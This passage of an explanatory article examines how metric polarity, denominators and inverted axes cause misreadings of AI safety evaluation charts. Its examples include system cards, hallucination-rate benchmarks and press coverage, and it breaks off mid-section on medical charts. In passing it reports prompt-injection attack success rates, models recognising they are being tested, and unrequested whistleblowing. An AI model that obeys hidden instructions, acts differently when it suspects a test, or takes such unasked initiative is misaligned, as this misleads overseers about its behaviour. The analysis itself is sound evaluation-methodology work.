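# How axis direction, metric polarity and chart design cause misreadings of AI safety evaluation results

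## What a safety evaluation figure shows and how it can be misread

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when something could go wrong, such as when a user asks for help with a crime or a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. Testers give the model a set of prompts or tasks, and a grader judges each response. The testers turn the judgements into a score or a rate, such as the share of harmful responses, and publish the results in tables and charts. A reader can misread these results by choosing the wrong model as the safer one, or by choosing the right model but misjudging how much safer it is.

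### From a test to a published number

A typical test appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's capability and safety tests, published at release.) Anthropic's testers sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the harmless response rate, the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. It scored 99.53% on the company's chat website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

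The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. OpenAI used language models to check each GPT-5 output against a metric named "not_unsafe", which an output passes if it does not break OpenAI's policy. The result depends on how strict the grader is. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, so it flagged many responses about illegal drugs that discouraged use but also gave procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have given the same responses a higher harmless response rate.

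The public sees results in system cards, in the shorter posts that announce a model, and on leaderboards, where outside firms rank models by score. Developers also act on the results. Anthropic, for example, uses findings from outside testers in its launch decisions, under a framework it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice attached to the European Union's AI Act. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what matters* that policymakers increasingly refer to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing models. They reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few tested capabilities rigorously, so even a carefully drawn chart can rest on a weak measurement.

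### Polarity, axis direction and two kinds of misreading

A metric's *polarity* is whether higher values, lower values, or values closest to a target are better. Suppose model A leaks a stored password in 2 of 100 tests and model B leaks it in 9. Model A is safer, so the leak rate has a lower-is-better polarity.

*Axis direction* is which way values increase along an axis. Readers expect a vertical axis to have small values at the bottom. If a designer puts 0% at the top and 10% at the bottom, the axis is inverted, and model B's point at 9% sits below model A's at 2%. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of eight misleading chart designs, defines an inverted axis the same way, as one that makes increasing values appear to decrease without changing the data.

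The *complement* of a result is the same result counted the other way. If a model leaks a password in 2 of 100 tests, it keeps the password in the other 98. The two versions can leave very different impressions. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy. The complement is 0.0466%, or about one violating output in 2,100.

*Message reversal* happens when a reader gets the direction of a difference or trend wrong. For example, a reader might see bars at 2% and 9%, assume that they show passwords kept, and wrongly conclude that model B is safer. *Message exaggeration* happens when a reader gets the direction right but overestimates the size, and understatement is the opposite error. A chart can exaggerate a difference if its axis begins at 96 and one model keeps the password in 97 tests and another in 98, because one bar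 is then twice as tall as the other although the models differ by a single test.

The distinction between reversal and exaggeration goes back to *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey et al., 2015), which sorted misleading charts by the kind of deception they cause and tested four of them on people recruited online. A short web guide, *Deceptive Visualization*, links each misreading to a type of question. Reversal makes readers wrongly answer "what does the chart show?", while exaggeration affects their answer to "how much bigger is it?"

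Polarity and axis direction are independent, so a reader who doesn't know whether a safety chart's bars count failures or successes can reverse its message even when the axis runs in the ordinary direction. Lo and colleagues (2022) labelled real-world misleading charts for *Misinformed by Visualization* and found inverted axes comparatively rare, although research on misleading charts gives them a great deal of attention, much of it because of one notorious graph of gun deaths in Florida. Their collection was not about AI, but if the same holds for AI reports, unclear polarity is probably the more common cause of reversed readings.

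### Why a taller bar looks like a better model

Most capability benchmarks count successes, such as software bugs fixed or exam questions answered, so a taller bar means a better model. Readers also tend to see these charts first. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, has sections on performance, coding, cybersecurity and science before the one on safety and alignment. A reader who has seen several higher-is-better results will likely expect the next figure to work the same way.

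Lower scores are better on many safety metrics, partly because testers look for failures and so tend to count them. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has examples of both directions. The harmless response rate is better when higher, but the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, is better when lower. The two rates are in neighbouring columns of one table in the child safety results. For attacks with hidden instructions, Anthropic reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed in making the model misbehave, so lower is safer.

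Some safety tests measure a dangerous skill, so a high score is a warning. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run a simulated social media influence campaign meant to depress voter turnout. It scored a median of 29.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 for the earlier Mythos 5. In a note below the table, Anthropic explains that a higher score means greater potential help to a malicious actor, whereas a similar rise on a coding benchmark would be good news.

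The direction that indicates improvement can also change from one chart to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a chart of the company's own tests with hidden instructions shows the defender's success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the new model. The next chart, of a test by the security firm Gray Swan, shows the attacker's success rate, which fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Both results are improvements. OpenAI states the direction of each chart, as Anthropic generally does, but such notes are easily lost when someone copies the image without the surrounding text.

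### The chain from behaviour to reader

Direction is only one source of error between a model's behaviour and a reader's conclusion. McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020), in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, divide the process of making and reading a chart into four stages: curating the data, wrangling it into usable form, visualizing it, and reading the result. They call a chart a "mirage" when it supports a message at a glance but not on closer inspection. In one of their examples, total energy use across all countries appeared to fall sharply in 2012, while the average appeared to rise sharply. Both trends were artefacts of missing data, which neither line chart gave any sign of. Most countries had no record for 2012, and those that did were richer countries that use more energy.

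For a safety figure, a finer division into seven links is useful. The table follows an invented test through all of them.

| Link | Invented example | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model obeys instructions hidden in an email | The test emails are unlike real ones |
| Metric | Share of hidden instructions obeyed | Testers disagree on what counts as a failure, or leave the polarity unstated |
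| Number | 30 of 1,000, or 3% | A wrong setting or a miscalculation |
| Axis | Vertical, from 0% up to 10% | The designer inverts the axis or cuts it short |
| Mark | A bar ending at 3% | The bar's height does not match the number |
| Caption | "Attack success rate; lower is better" | The caption has the wrong model or the wrong direction |
| Headline | "New model resists 97% of hidden instructions" | The writer drops the test conditions or mistakes 3% for the share resisted |

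Recent AI reports contain examples at most of these links. At the level of behaviour, Anthropic's influence campaign test used simulated users as targets, so the score could not show whether real people would have been persuaded, and Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. OpenAI built several of its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average use. A reader who misses the warning will overestimate how often the model fails in everyday conversation.

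Claude Fable 5's scores depended on how testing firms treated requests that the model's safeguards passed to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores with those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The same refusal could therefore count as a failure on a capability test and as a success on a safety test.

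A percentage derived from a graded scale can also be misread. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test, and Anthropic reported that 43% scored 6 or higher. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that the system card leaves the prevalence of such awareness unclear. The scoring rule cheema quotes supports this complaint, because scores of 2 to 5 include transcripts in which the model was aware of a test but the awareness was not connected to anything it did. The 43% is therefore not the share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test, though a hurried reader could easily think it is.

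The numbers in a figure may be wrong. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Labels and captions can also be wrong. Two days after releasing the June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and fixed an error in its description of another figure.

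OpenAI's GPT-5.4 document mistakenly introduces the prevalence of "not_unsafe" outputs as the expected proportion of outputs that are "violative". But the table's heading reads "higher is better", and the worked example gives 99.9534% as the proportion of outputs that do *not* violate the policy. A reader who relied on the introductory sentence alone would conclude that almost all outputs violate the policy.

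Headlines usually leave out test conditions, which can reverse the message. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 had a higher harmless response rate than Fable 5.1, 96.34% against 94.67%. On the chat website, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate, 99.53% against 98.54%, so a headline could cite a real figure to call either model safer. Test conditions also affect the size of a result. On Gray Swan's test, the chance that an attacker broke through Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen, and readers who see only one of those figures will miss the tenfold difference.

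### The EvalEval Coalition on evaluation charts

Chart design drew public criticism in August 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a chart in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Other critics noticed that Anthropic had announced Claude Opus 4.1 without error bars, which show how much a result might vary by chance. The EvalEval Coalition, which works to improve the methods and documentation of AI testing, responded on 12 August with *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025).

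The coalition lists four common faults:

- Charts give no indication of uncertainty, so readers cannot separate a real improvement from noise.
- Truncated axes make a small gain look like a breakthrough.
- Developers select the results that suit their story and leave out counter-examples and failed experiments.
- Context is missing, such as the size of the test set or a change in method between the models compared.

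The article is a commentary prompted by one week's launches. It does not count how often each fault occurs, but it does explain why they occur. Developers use evaluations to market their models, to measure performance when deciding on a release, and to assess risk, all under severe time pressure. A few percentage points on a prominent benchmark can win customers, and investors use the results to judge a company's progress. The coalition adds that, as laws such as the EU's AI Act take effect, safety results also become a legal defence for launching a more powerful model.

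The coalition's list does not include polarity. An unlabelled direction could count as missing context, but the details the coalition names under that heading are test-set size, variance, changes in method and comparison conditions. Its point about competing purposes still applies to direction. OpenAI's rise in defender success from 96.23% to 99.79% looks modest on an axis that starts at zero. The same result counted as successful attacks is a fall from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. A marketing team may prefer a tall bar near 100%, while someone assessing risk needs to know how many attacks still get through. Both versions are accurate, and the developer's choice between them determines whether the safer model gets the taller or shorter bar.

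## Working out which direction is good for each metric

The people running a test have to decide what counts as a good result before charting it, but the answer may be so obvious to them that they don't write it down. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a short report on Claude Opus 4.1, is a useful first example because most of its captions state which direction is good, and this varies by metric.

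### Four kinds of polarity

The addendum's first results table gives the harmless response rate on requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, with the note "higher numbers are better". Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% and its predecessor, Opus 4, scored 97.27%. The next table gives the over-refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive topics, where "lower is better". Opus 4.1 scored 0.08% and Opus 4 scored 0.05%. The two tables have the same rows and nearly the same column headings, so readers get little warning that the better direction has switched.

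Other metrics are best at a target value. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) asks questions about people from different social groups and checks whether the model's answers follow stereotypes. The ideal score is zero. A positive score means the answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means they lean against it. On questions that contained enough information to settle the answer, Opus 4.1 scored −0.51 and Opus 4 scored −0.60. On questions that did not, they scored 0.20 and 0.21. Opus 4.1 was closer to zero both times, though the differences were within the margin of error. Its score was higher than Opus 4's on the first set of questions and lower on the second, so a reader who applies either "higher is better" or "lower is better" to both sets will misread one of them. The table below gives the accuracy scores from the same benchmark, for which higher is better.

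Whether a refusal is good depends on the prompt. A model should decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not how a vaccine works. To interpret a chart headed "refusal rate", readers therefore need to know which sort of prompt the testers used. They also need the results on both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model could get a perfect harmless response rate by refusing everything, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering everything. Opus 4.1's harmless response rate of 98.76% is impressive partly because its over-refusal rate stayed near zero. A higher harmless response rate doesn't have to mean more over-refusal, because a model can respond harmlessly without refusing, for example by giving safety advice.

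Sometimes even the testers are unsure which direction is good. Anthropic had an auditor model hold simulated conversations with Opus 4.1 and scored the transcripts on eight traits, including deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to whistleblow. The caption reads "Lower is generally better". The word "generally" is sensible because one of the traits is taking unexpected initiative, which some users would welcome. Two pages later, a figure based on the same transcripts gives no direction. It includes a score for behaviour that a judge model considered "actively admirable". The judge model rated some whistleblowing as admirable, although Anthropic had not aimed for it in training and found it concerning. Since most readers would assume that more admirable behaviour is better, the same act could count against the model in the first figure and apparently in its favour in the second.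 Anthropic was probably right not to give a direction, but a note such as "no preferred direction" would have shown readers that the omission was deliberate.

Longer documents switch direction more often. The appendix to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers harmful requests, then harmless ones, then BBQ, then malicious influence campaigns, where greater skill makes a model more dangerous, all within a dozen pages. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still mix directions. Making every metric point the same way may not be worthwhile, since it would require names like "non-over-refusal rate". Stating the direction on every figure is a more realistic goal.

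### The same result counted as failures

Counting the complement reverses a metric's polarity. Opus 4.1's harmless response rate was 1.49 percentage points higher than Opus 4's. Counted as failures, harmful responses fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, which is a cut of 55%:

(2.73 − 1.24) ÷ 2.73 = 0.546

For every 1,000 requests like those in the test, Opus 4 would give about 27 harmful responses and Opus 4.1 about 12.

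OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) switches from reporting failures to reporting successes within a page. It covers an October 2025 update meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. The introduction reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of OpenAI's desired behaviour. The tables then give "not_unsafe" scores, the share of outputs that do not break policy, so an improvement appears as a rise. A reader still looking for a reduction could take the rise for bad news, although the main table's title states that higher is better. The table below converts some of the scores into failure rates.

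| Test category | Outputs within policy, August → October | Violations, August → October | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% → 97.6% | 49.3% → 2.4% | 95% fewer |
| Mental health | 27.3% → 92.6% | 72.7% → 7.4% | 90% fewer |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% → 95.9% | 9.4% → 4.1% | 56% fewer |
| Non-violent hate | 80.0% → 85.3% | 20.0% → 14.7% | 27% fewer |
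| Threatening harassment | 65.3% → 70.6% | 34.7% → 29.4% | 15% fewer |
| Extremism | 93.3% → 92.5% | 6.7% → 7.5% | 12% more |

The scores for sexual content involving minors, non-violent hate and threatening harassment all rose by 5.3 points. But the cut in violations ranges from 15% to 56%, because the older model had far more violations in some categories than in others. No category in OpenAI's table shows a cut of 65% to 80%, the range given in the introduction. That range refers to responses that fall short of desired behaviour, which is a different standard from breaking policy. OpenAI gives the details in a separate blog post.

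Counting failures suits questions about harm because, if a product receives a fixed number of dangerous requests, a 55% cut in the failure rate means 55% fewer harmful responses. This holds only if the test resembles real use. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, as it later did for GPT-6 Astra, so the 90% cut in mental health failures may overstate the change for ordinary users.

When failures are very rare, a difference in percentage points is usually the fairer description. Opus 4.1's over-refusal rate was 0.08%, against 0.05% for Opus 4. Calling this a 60% increase in needless refusals would be arithmetically correct but misleading, because it amounts to three more refusals in 10,000, and the margin of error on each rate is larger than the rate itself. In OpenAI's tests with images, the score for attack planning fell from 1.000 to 0.995. The older model's recorded failure rate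 was zero, so a percentage increase in failures can't be calculated.

Framing is most misleading when a writer changes it to suit the result. The same change on extremism sounds like noise when described as "down 0.8 points" and like a problem when described as "12% more violations". A developer could report every improvement as a percentage cut in failures and every setback as a small change in points, which would mislead readers even though each sentence was accurate. Writers can prevent this by giving both the old and new rates and using the same framing for every category.

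### What a hallucination rate is a share of

A percentage also depends on the total it is a share of. Readers who have the wrong total in mind will misread the percentage even if they are told which direction is good. This happened with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure whether a model knows facts and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering.

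The benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines accuracy as the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It defines the hallucination rate, for which lower is better, as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate therefore shows how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it failed to get right. To find the share of *all* questions that it answered wrongly, a reader has to multiply by the share it failed to get right:

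wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%. According to Artificial Analysis, its accuracy was 54%, among the highest of any model at the time. Out of 100 questions, it would have answered about 54 correctly and 42 incorrectly, and declined or partly answered the other 4. The hallucination rate is 91% because it is the 42 wrong answers divided by the 46 questions the model did not get right, not by all 100.

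### How the press read the 91%

The figure alarmed people, including one who asked in a social media post on 18 December whether anyone could use the model "for anything serious". TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reproduced the post and corrected the likely misreading, explaining that the rate did not mean that 91% of all the model's answers were false. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* made the same correction and quoted Artificial Analysis's definition, although its headline was harsher than its text.

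Both articles were less careful about the rest of the definition. TechRadar described the relevant questions as ones with no correct answer in the training data or no definitive public source. But Jackson and colleagues drew the questions from authoritative sources, and the denominator includes every question the model did not answer correctly, whatever the reason. VICE wrote that the model was the most accurate "when it knows a query's answer", but accuracy on this benchmark covers all questions, whether or not the model knows the answer.

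Other publications printed the wrong denominator. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defined the rate as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts". This leaves out the questions that a model declines and, taken literally, would give every model that made a mistake a rate of 100%. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gave the formula as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". That can't be right, because the article gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to more than 100% if both were shares of the same questions.

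Artificial Analysis had contributed to the confusion. The headline of its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), said that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer". Here, "hallucinate" means to give a wrong answer, counted out of all questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the three exceptions, but its published hallucination rate was 48% and its accuracy was 36%. Comparing those two percentages would suggest that Opus 4.1 also hallucinated more often than it was right. Out of all questions, it was wrong on about 31% and right on 36%.

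Another company may use a different denominator for the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.46 and a hallucination rate of 0.49 for the August version of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's addendum does not define the denominator, but the two numbers add up to 0.95, which suggests that both are shares of all questions and that the model left about 5% unanswered. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the same result would be 0.49 ÷ 0.54, or 91%, the same figure that caused alarm about Gemini 3 Flash. A reader comparing OpenAI's 49% with Google's 91% would therefore be comparing different quantities. The matching 91% figures do not show that the models are equally unreliable, because the two tests use different questions.

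### Recomputing the rate for newer models

Artificial Analysis (2026) published accuracy and hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in September. The last column of the table converts these rates into the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. It does the same with the figures for Gemini 3 Flash and those that DeepLearning.AI gave for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Wrong answers out of all questions (lower is better) |
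|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |

The 9-point gap between the two Fable models' hallucination rates shrinks to less than 2 points when the denominator is all questions. The same change reverses the ranking of Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate is almost 15 points lower, yet it answered about a third of all questions wrongly, compared with less than a quarter for Fable 5.1. A reader who knew that lower was better but didn't know the denominator would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.5 gives fewer false answers.

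A model's hallucination rate can get worse even when the model has only improved. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declines the other 25. Its hallucination rate is the 25 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but there are now only 40 questions it doesn't get right, so the rate rises to 62.5%.

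The rate is still useful, as Artificial Analysis intended, for showing what a model tends to do when it lacks an answer, and so for deciding whether to trust it to admit ignorance. Someone who wants to know how many false answers to expect needs false answers as a share of all questions, and even that figure applies only to questions as hard as those in the benchmark.

A large change in the hallucination rate can be informative even without converting it to a share of all questions. In a post on GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen to 51%, from 92% for the previous model, while accuracy had risen modestly. Because accuracy rose, the model left a smaller share of questions without a correct answer, so wrong answers as a share of all questions fell by at least 45%, whatever the exact accuracy.

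The definition is easy to paraphrase inaccurately, and even the firm that wrote it has done so. In its September post, Artificial Analysis explained Fable 5.1's 72.6% as the share of the questions it did not get correct that it had "attempted to respond" to. But the same post gives an attempt rate of 93.4%. Subtracting the 67.2% of questions that the model got correct leaves 26.2% that it attempted without success, which is 80% of those it did not get correct. The gap between 80% and 72.6% is presumably due to partial answers, which are attempts but do not count as incorrect.

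Artificial Analysis also publishes the complement of the hallucination rate. Its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, combines several benchmarks into a total for which higher is better. The index therefore includes "1 - Hallucination Rate" as one component and accuracy as another, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' release page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, uses the same label, whereas the benchmark's own page shows the rate itself. For Fable 5.1's September result, the complement is 27.4%, meaning that the model declined or gave a partial answer on 27.4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Readers could easily mistake this for the share of all questions answered correctly.

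### The index from −100 to 100

AA-Omniscience's third metric is an index that counts every question. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for an incorrect one and gets nothing for declining. Artificial Analysis scales the total to run from −100 to 100, and higher is better. The index is therefore accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly. This is 65.4 − 22.0 for Fable 5 and 67.2 − 23.8 for Fable 5.1. Both come to 43.4, which agrees with Artificial Analysis's statement that the two models' index scores were level.

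The scoring rule is meant to discourage guessing. If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, attempting the question changes its score by *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so an attempt raises its expected score only when the model is more likely than not to be right. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess can never lower the score.

A score of zero is easy to misread on this scale. Artificial Analysis describes it as meaning that a model gives as many correct answers as incorrect ones, but a model that declined every question would also score zero. A negative score means that the model would have scored higher by declining every question. At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

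By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 with an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That result comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so it is not directly comparable with earlier scores. Version 1.1 also renamed the index "Net Score", which better describes how the number works.

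The index depends on a judgement that one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. That may be reasonable for general knowledge, but in medical or legal advice a confident error can do far more harm than a correct answer does good. A heavier penalty would make more sense there, and it could change the ranking. Two models with the same index can also behave differently, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did, so the accuracy and the share of wrong answers are worth publishing beside it.

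### Putting the direction and the denominator in the name

Most of these misreadings would be harder to make if the metric's name included its direction and denominator. A test designer can work out such a name in five steps:

1. Name the event that the metric counts, such as a wrong answer or a harmful response, and avoid double negatives like "not_unsafe".
2. Name the total of which it is a share, such as all questions or all harmless requests.
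3. Ask what an ideal model would score. If the answer depends on the prompt, split the metric into one for each type of prompt. If the testers cannot agree on an answer, write "no preferred direction".
4. Put the event, the total and the direction in the chart's title or axis label, so that they stay with the image. A data file can record the direction separately, in a field such as "lower_is_better".
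5. Check the name against real counts. If a colleague who has only the name and the raw counts cannot reproduce the published number, the name is still incomplete.

Applied to metrics from this section, the steps give names like these:

| Published name | Name with direction and denominator |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | Wrong answers, % of questions not answered correctly (lower is better) |
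| not_unsafe | Outputs within policy, % of outputs on difficult test prompts (higher is better) |
| Overall refusal rate (benign requests) | Refusals, % of harmless requests (lower is better) |
| Ambiguous bias (BBQ) | Lean towards stereotypes on questions without enough information, −100 to 100 (zero is best) |

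## Choosing which way the axis runs

Even with a clear name and direction, a harm rate has no entirely natural placement on an axis, because readers expect up to mean both more and good. A chart of passwords kept meets both expectations, but for a chart of passwords leaked the designer has to choose one. A model that leaks 9% of the time belongs above a model that leaks 2% if up means more, and below it if up means good.

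### "More is up" and "good is up"

*On the role of metaphor in information visualization* (2008) traces the link between height and quantity to a metaphor that nearly all languages share. English speakers say that the crime rate is going up, or ask someone to turn the heat down. Crime is bad, yet nobody describes an increase in it as a fall, so in ordinary speech "more is up" seems to override "good is up" when the two conflict. One figure in the paper shows the same data twice, once with bars rising from the bottom and once with bars hanging from the top. According to the caption, the rising version is easier to read, though this is only a subjective impression.

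People associate height with goodness, as in the expressions "uplifting" and "down in the dumps", and this affects how they read charts. *"Semantic Clashes" in Data Visualization*, a post by the newsletter filwd, observes that people take a rising metric for an improvement, and that visualization researchers know surprisingly little about when such associations clash with the data.

In *Conceptual Metaphor and Graphical Convention Influence the Interpretation of Line Graphs* (2021), Woodin, Winter and Padilla tested the two expectations against each other. They ran two experiments, each with 300 participants, using line graphs of good quantities such as vacation days and bad ones such as murders. According to the study materials in Woodin's *dataviz* archive, there were six groups of participants. Two groups saw ordinary graphs, with the quantity on either the vertical or the horizontal axis,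 and the other four saw graphs with one axis inverted. Every group saw rising and falling trends in both good and bad quantities. When a graph of murders has an inverted vertical axis, the highest numbers are at the bottom, so up means good but no longer means more.

Participants found graphs easier to interpret when up meant good. But inverting the axis hindered them more than this alignment helped, and Woodin and colleagues warn designers against inverting axes.

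They also found that graphs of good quantities were easier to interpret than graphs of bad ones. This indirectly supports charting passwords kept instead of passwords leaked, but vacation days and murders are different subjects, not two ways of counting the same events. Graphs with the quantity on the horizontal axis were also easier to interpret. Horizontal bars might therefore suit harm rates, perhaps because "right" suggests "good" less strongly than "up" does, but the study did not include bar charts.

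### How often readers misread an inverted axis

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey and colleagues tested four deceptive charts, one of which had an inverted axis. Readers were more likely to misread the deceptive charts than accurate ones.

Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024) compared 14 types of misleading graph in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*. For each type they drew four misleading graphs and paired each with a conventional graph of the same data. They recruited 78 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest and excluded 10 who failed simple attention checks. After watching a video with instructions to work quickly, as they would when scrolling through social media, every student saw all 112 graphs.

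The students answered 97.0% of questions correctly on line graphs with a conventional vertical axis, but only 16.5% when the axis was inverted. The questions were multiple choice with three to six options, so random guessing would have scored between 17% and 33%. The students did no better than guessing on the inverted graphs, presumably because one of the wrong options matched the trend the graph appeared to show.

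Of the 14 types, only uneven time intervals caused a bigger drop in accuracy. Running the horizontal axis of a scatter plot from right to left cut accuracy from 97.7% to 26.8%, so moving an inverted metric onto the horizontal axis is unlikely to prevent misreadings. By comparison, truncating the axis of a bar chart cut accuracy from 86.7% to 61.0%. Rho and colleagues conclude that readers rely heavily on values increasing upwards or to the right.

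Their paper also gives an odds ratio of about 7 for the inverted line graph. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages, since odds of 97.0 to 3.0 are about 160 times odds of 16.5 to 83.5, so the accuracy rates are the better figures to quote.

The students were in a hurry, and a careful reader of a system card would surely do better than 16.5%. Some evidence suggests that people can adjust to an inverted axis when the task is different. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) describes two experiments in which Bradley and colleagues asked people to rate how large the values in a scatter plot were. On ordinary axes, people gave higher ratings when the points were near the top of the chart. On inverted axes, the pattern reversed, which suggests that people were judging how close the points were to the high end of the scale rather than how high they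 were on the page. People may consult the axis when they rate the size of values, but they seem to read the slope of a line without checking it.

Language models can make the same mistake, which matters when people ask a chatbot to summarize a report. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub and Islam, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly inferred a falling trend from a chart with an inverted vertical axis.

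### The Florida gun deaths chart

The best-known inverted axis is in a 2014 Reuters chart titled "Gun deaths in Florida", which *Decision making with visualizations* credits to Christine Chan. It shows the number of gun murders before and after 2005, when Florida passed its "stand your ground" law, which allows people to use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. Zero is at the top of the vertical axis, so the line drops steeply after 2005 even though murders rose, and many readers thought the law had saved lives.

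PolicyViz, a website about data visualization, compares the Florida chart with *Iraq's Bloody Toll*, a graphic by Simon Scarr in the South China Morning Post that also plots deaths downwards from zero. Scarr drew separate red bars with rounded ends, which hang from the top of the page like dripping blood. The red is obviously the quantity, and a longer bar obviously means more deaths. The Florida chart has a solid red area with a thick black line along its lower edge, and its horizontal axis is in the usual place at the bottom. Readers can easily mistake the black line for an ordinary line graph and the red for background.

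The Iraq graphic is the only successful use of an inverted vertical axis that PolicyViz could recall. It offers little guidance for safety charts, because Scarr inverted the axis to emphasize how many people had died, whereas a designer who inverts a harm rate usually wants the safer model to look better.

PolicyViz also discusses a June 2020 chart of COVID-19 in Pike County, Kentucky. Its vertical axis was inverted, so confirmed cases and recoveries both appeared to fall while they were rising. The rise in cases therefore looked like an improvement, and the rise in recoveries looked like a setback. A safety figure that plots harmful and harmless responses on one inverted axis would have the same defect.

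Inverted axes look even rarer in *Misinformed by Visualization* once repeats are removed. Of the 1,143 charts with at least one fault, only 19 had an inverted axis, and 11 of those were copies of the Florida chart. The other eight make up less than 1% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because Lo and colleagues searched for charts that people had already reported as misleading, so their search would have missed inverted axes that nobody noticed.

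An inverted axis is also easy to produce. *ChartAttack* (2026), a study of whether language models will follow malicious instructions to make misleading charts, describes how to invert an axis by changing one setting in the chart's file from "bottom-to-top" to "top-to-bottom".

### Medical charts that mix good and bad scales

Doctors who treat cancer, like readers of system cards, work with some scores where higher is better and others where higher is worse. *Patients' and health professionals' understanding of and preferences for graphical presentation styles* describes a common quality-of-life questionnaire, the EORTC QLQ-C30, which has five scales for functioning and nine for symptoms, all scored from 0 to 100. A high score is good on the physical functioning scale but bad on the pain scale.

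Brundage, Blackford and colleagues (2017), in *Presenting comparative study PRO results to clinicians and researchers*, tested what happens when every scale points the same way. ("PRO" stands for patient-reported outcome, such as a patient's own rating of pain.) They surveyed 233 cancer clinicians and 248 researchers who specialize in such outcomes. Everyone saw results from the same invented trial of two treatments, X and Y, as line graphs in one of three formats chosen at random:

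- In the "better" format, a higher line always meant that patients were doing better.
- In the "more" format, a higher line meant more of whatever the graph measured, so it was good for physical function and bad for pain.
- In the "normed" format, the scores were relative to a general population average of 50.

Participants used the first graphs they saw to say which treatment was better for physical function and which was better for pain. The last column of the table gives the share of clinicians and researchers combined who chose the wrong treatment for pain, which is a message reversal.

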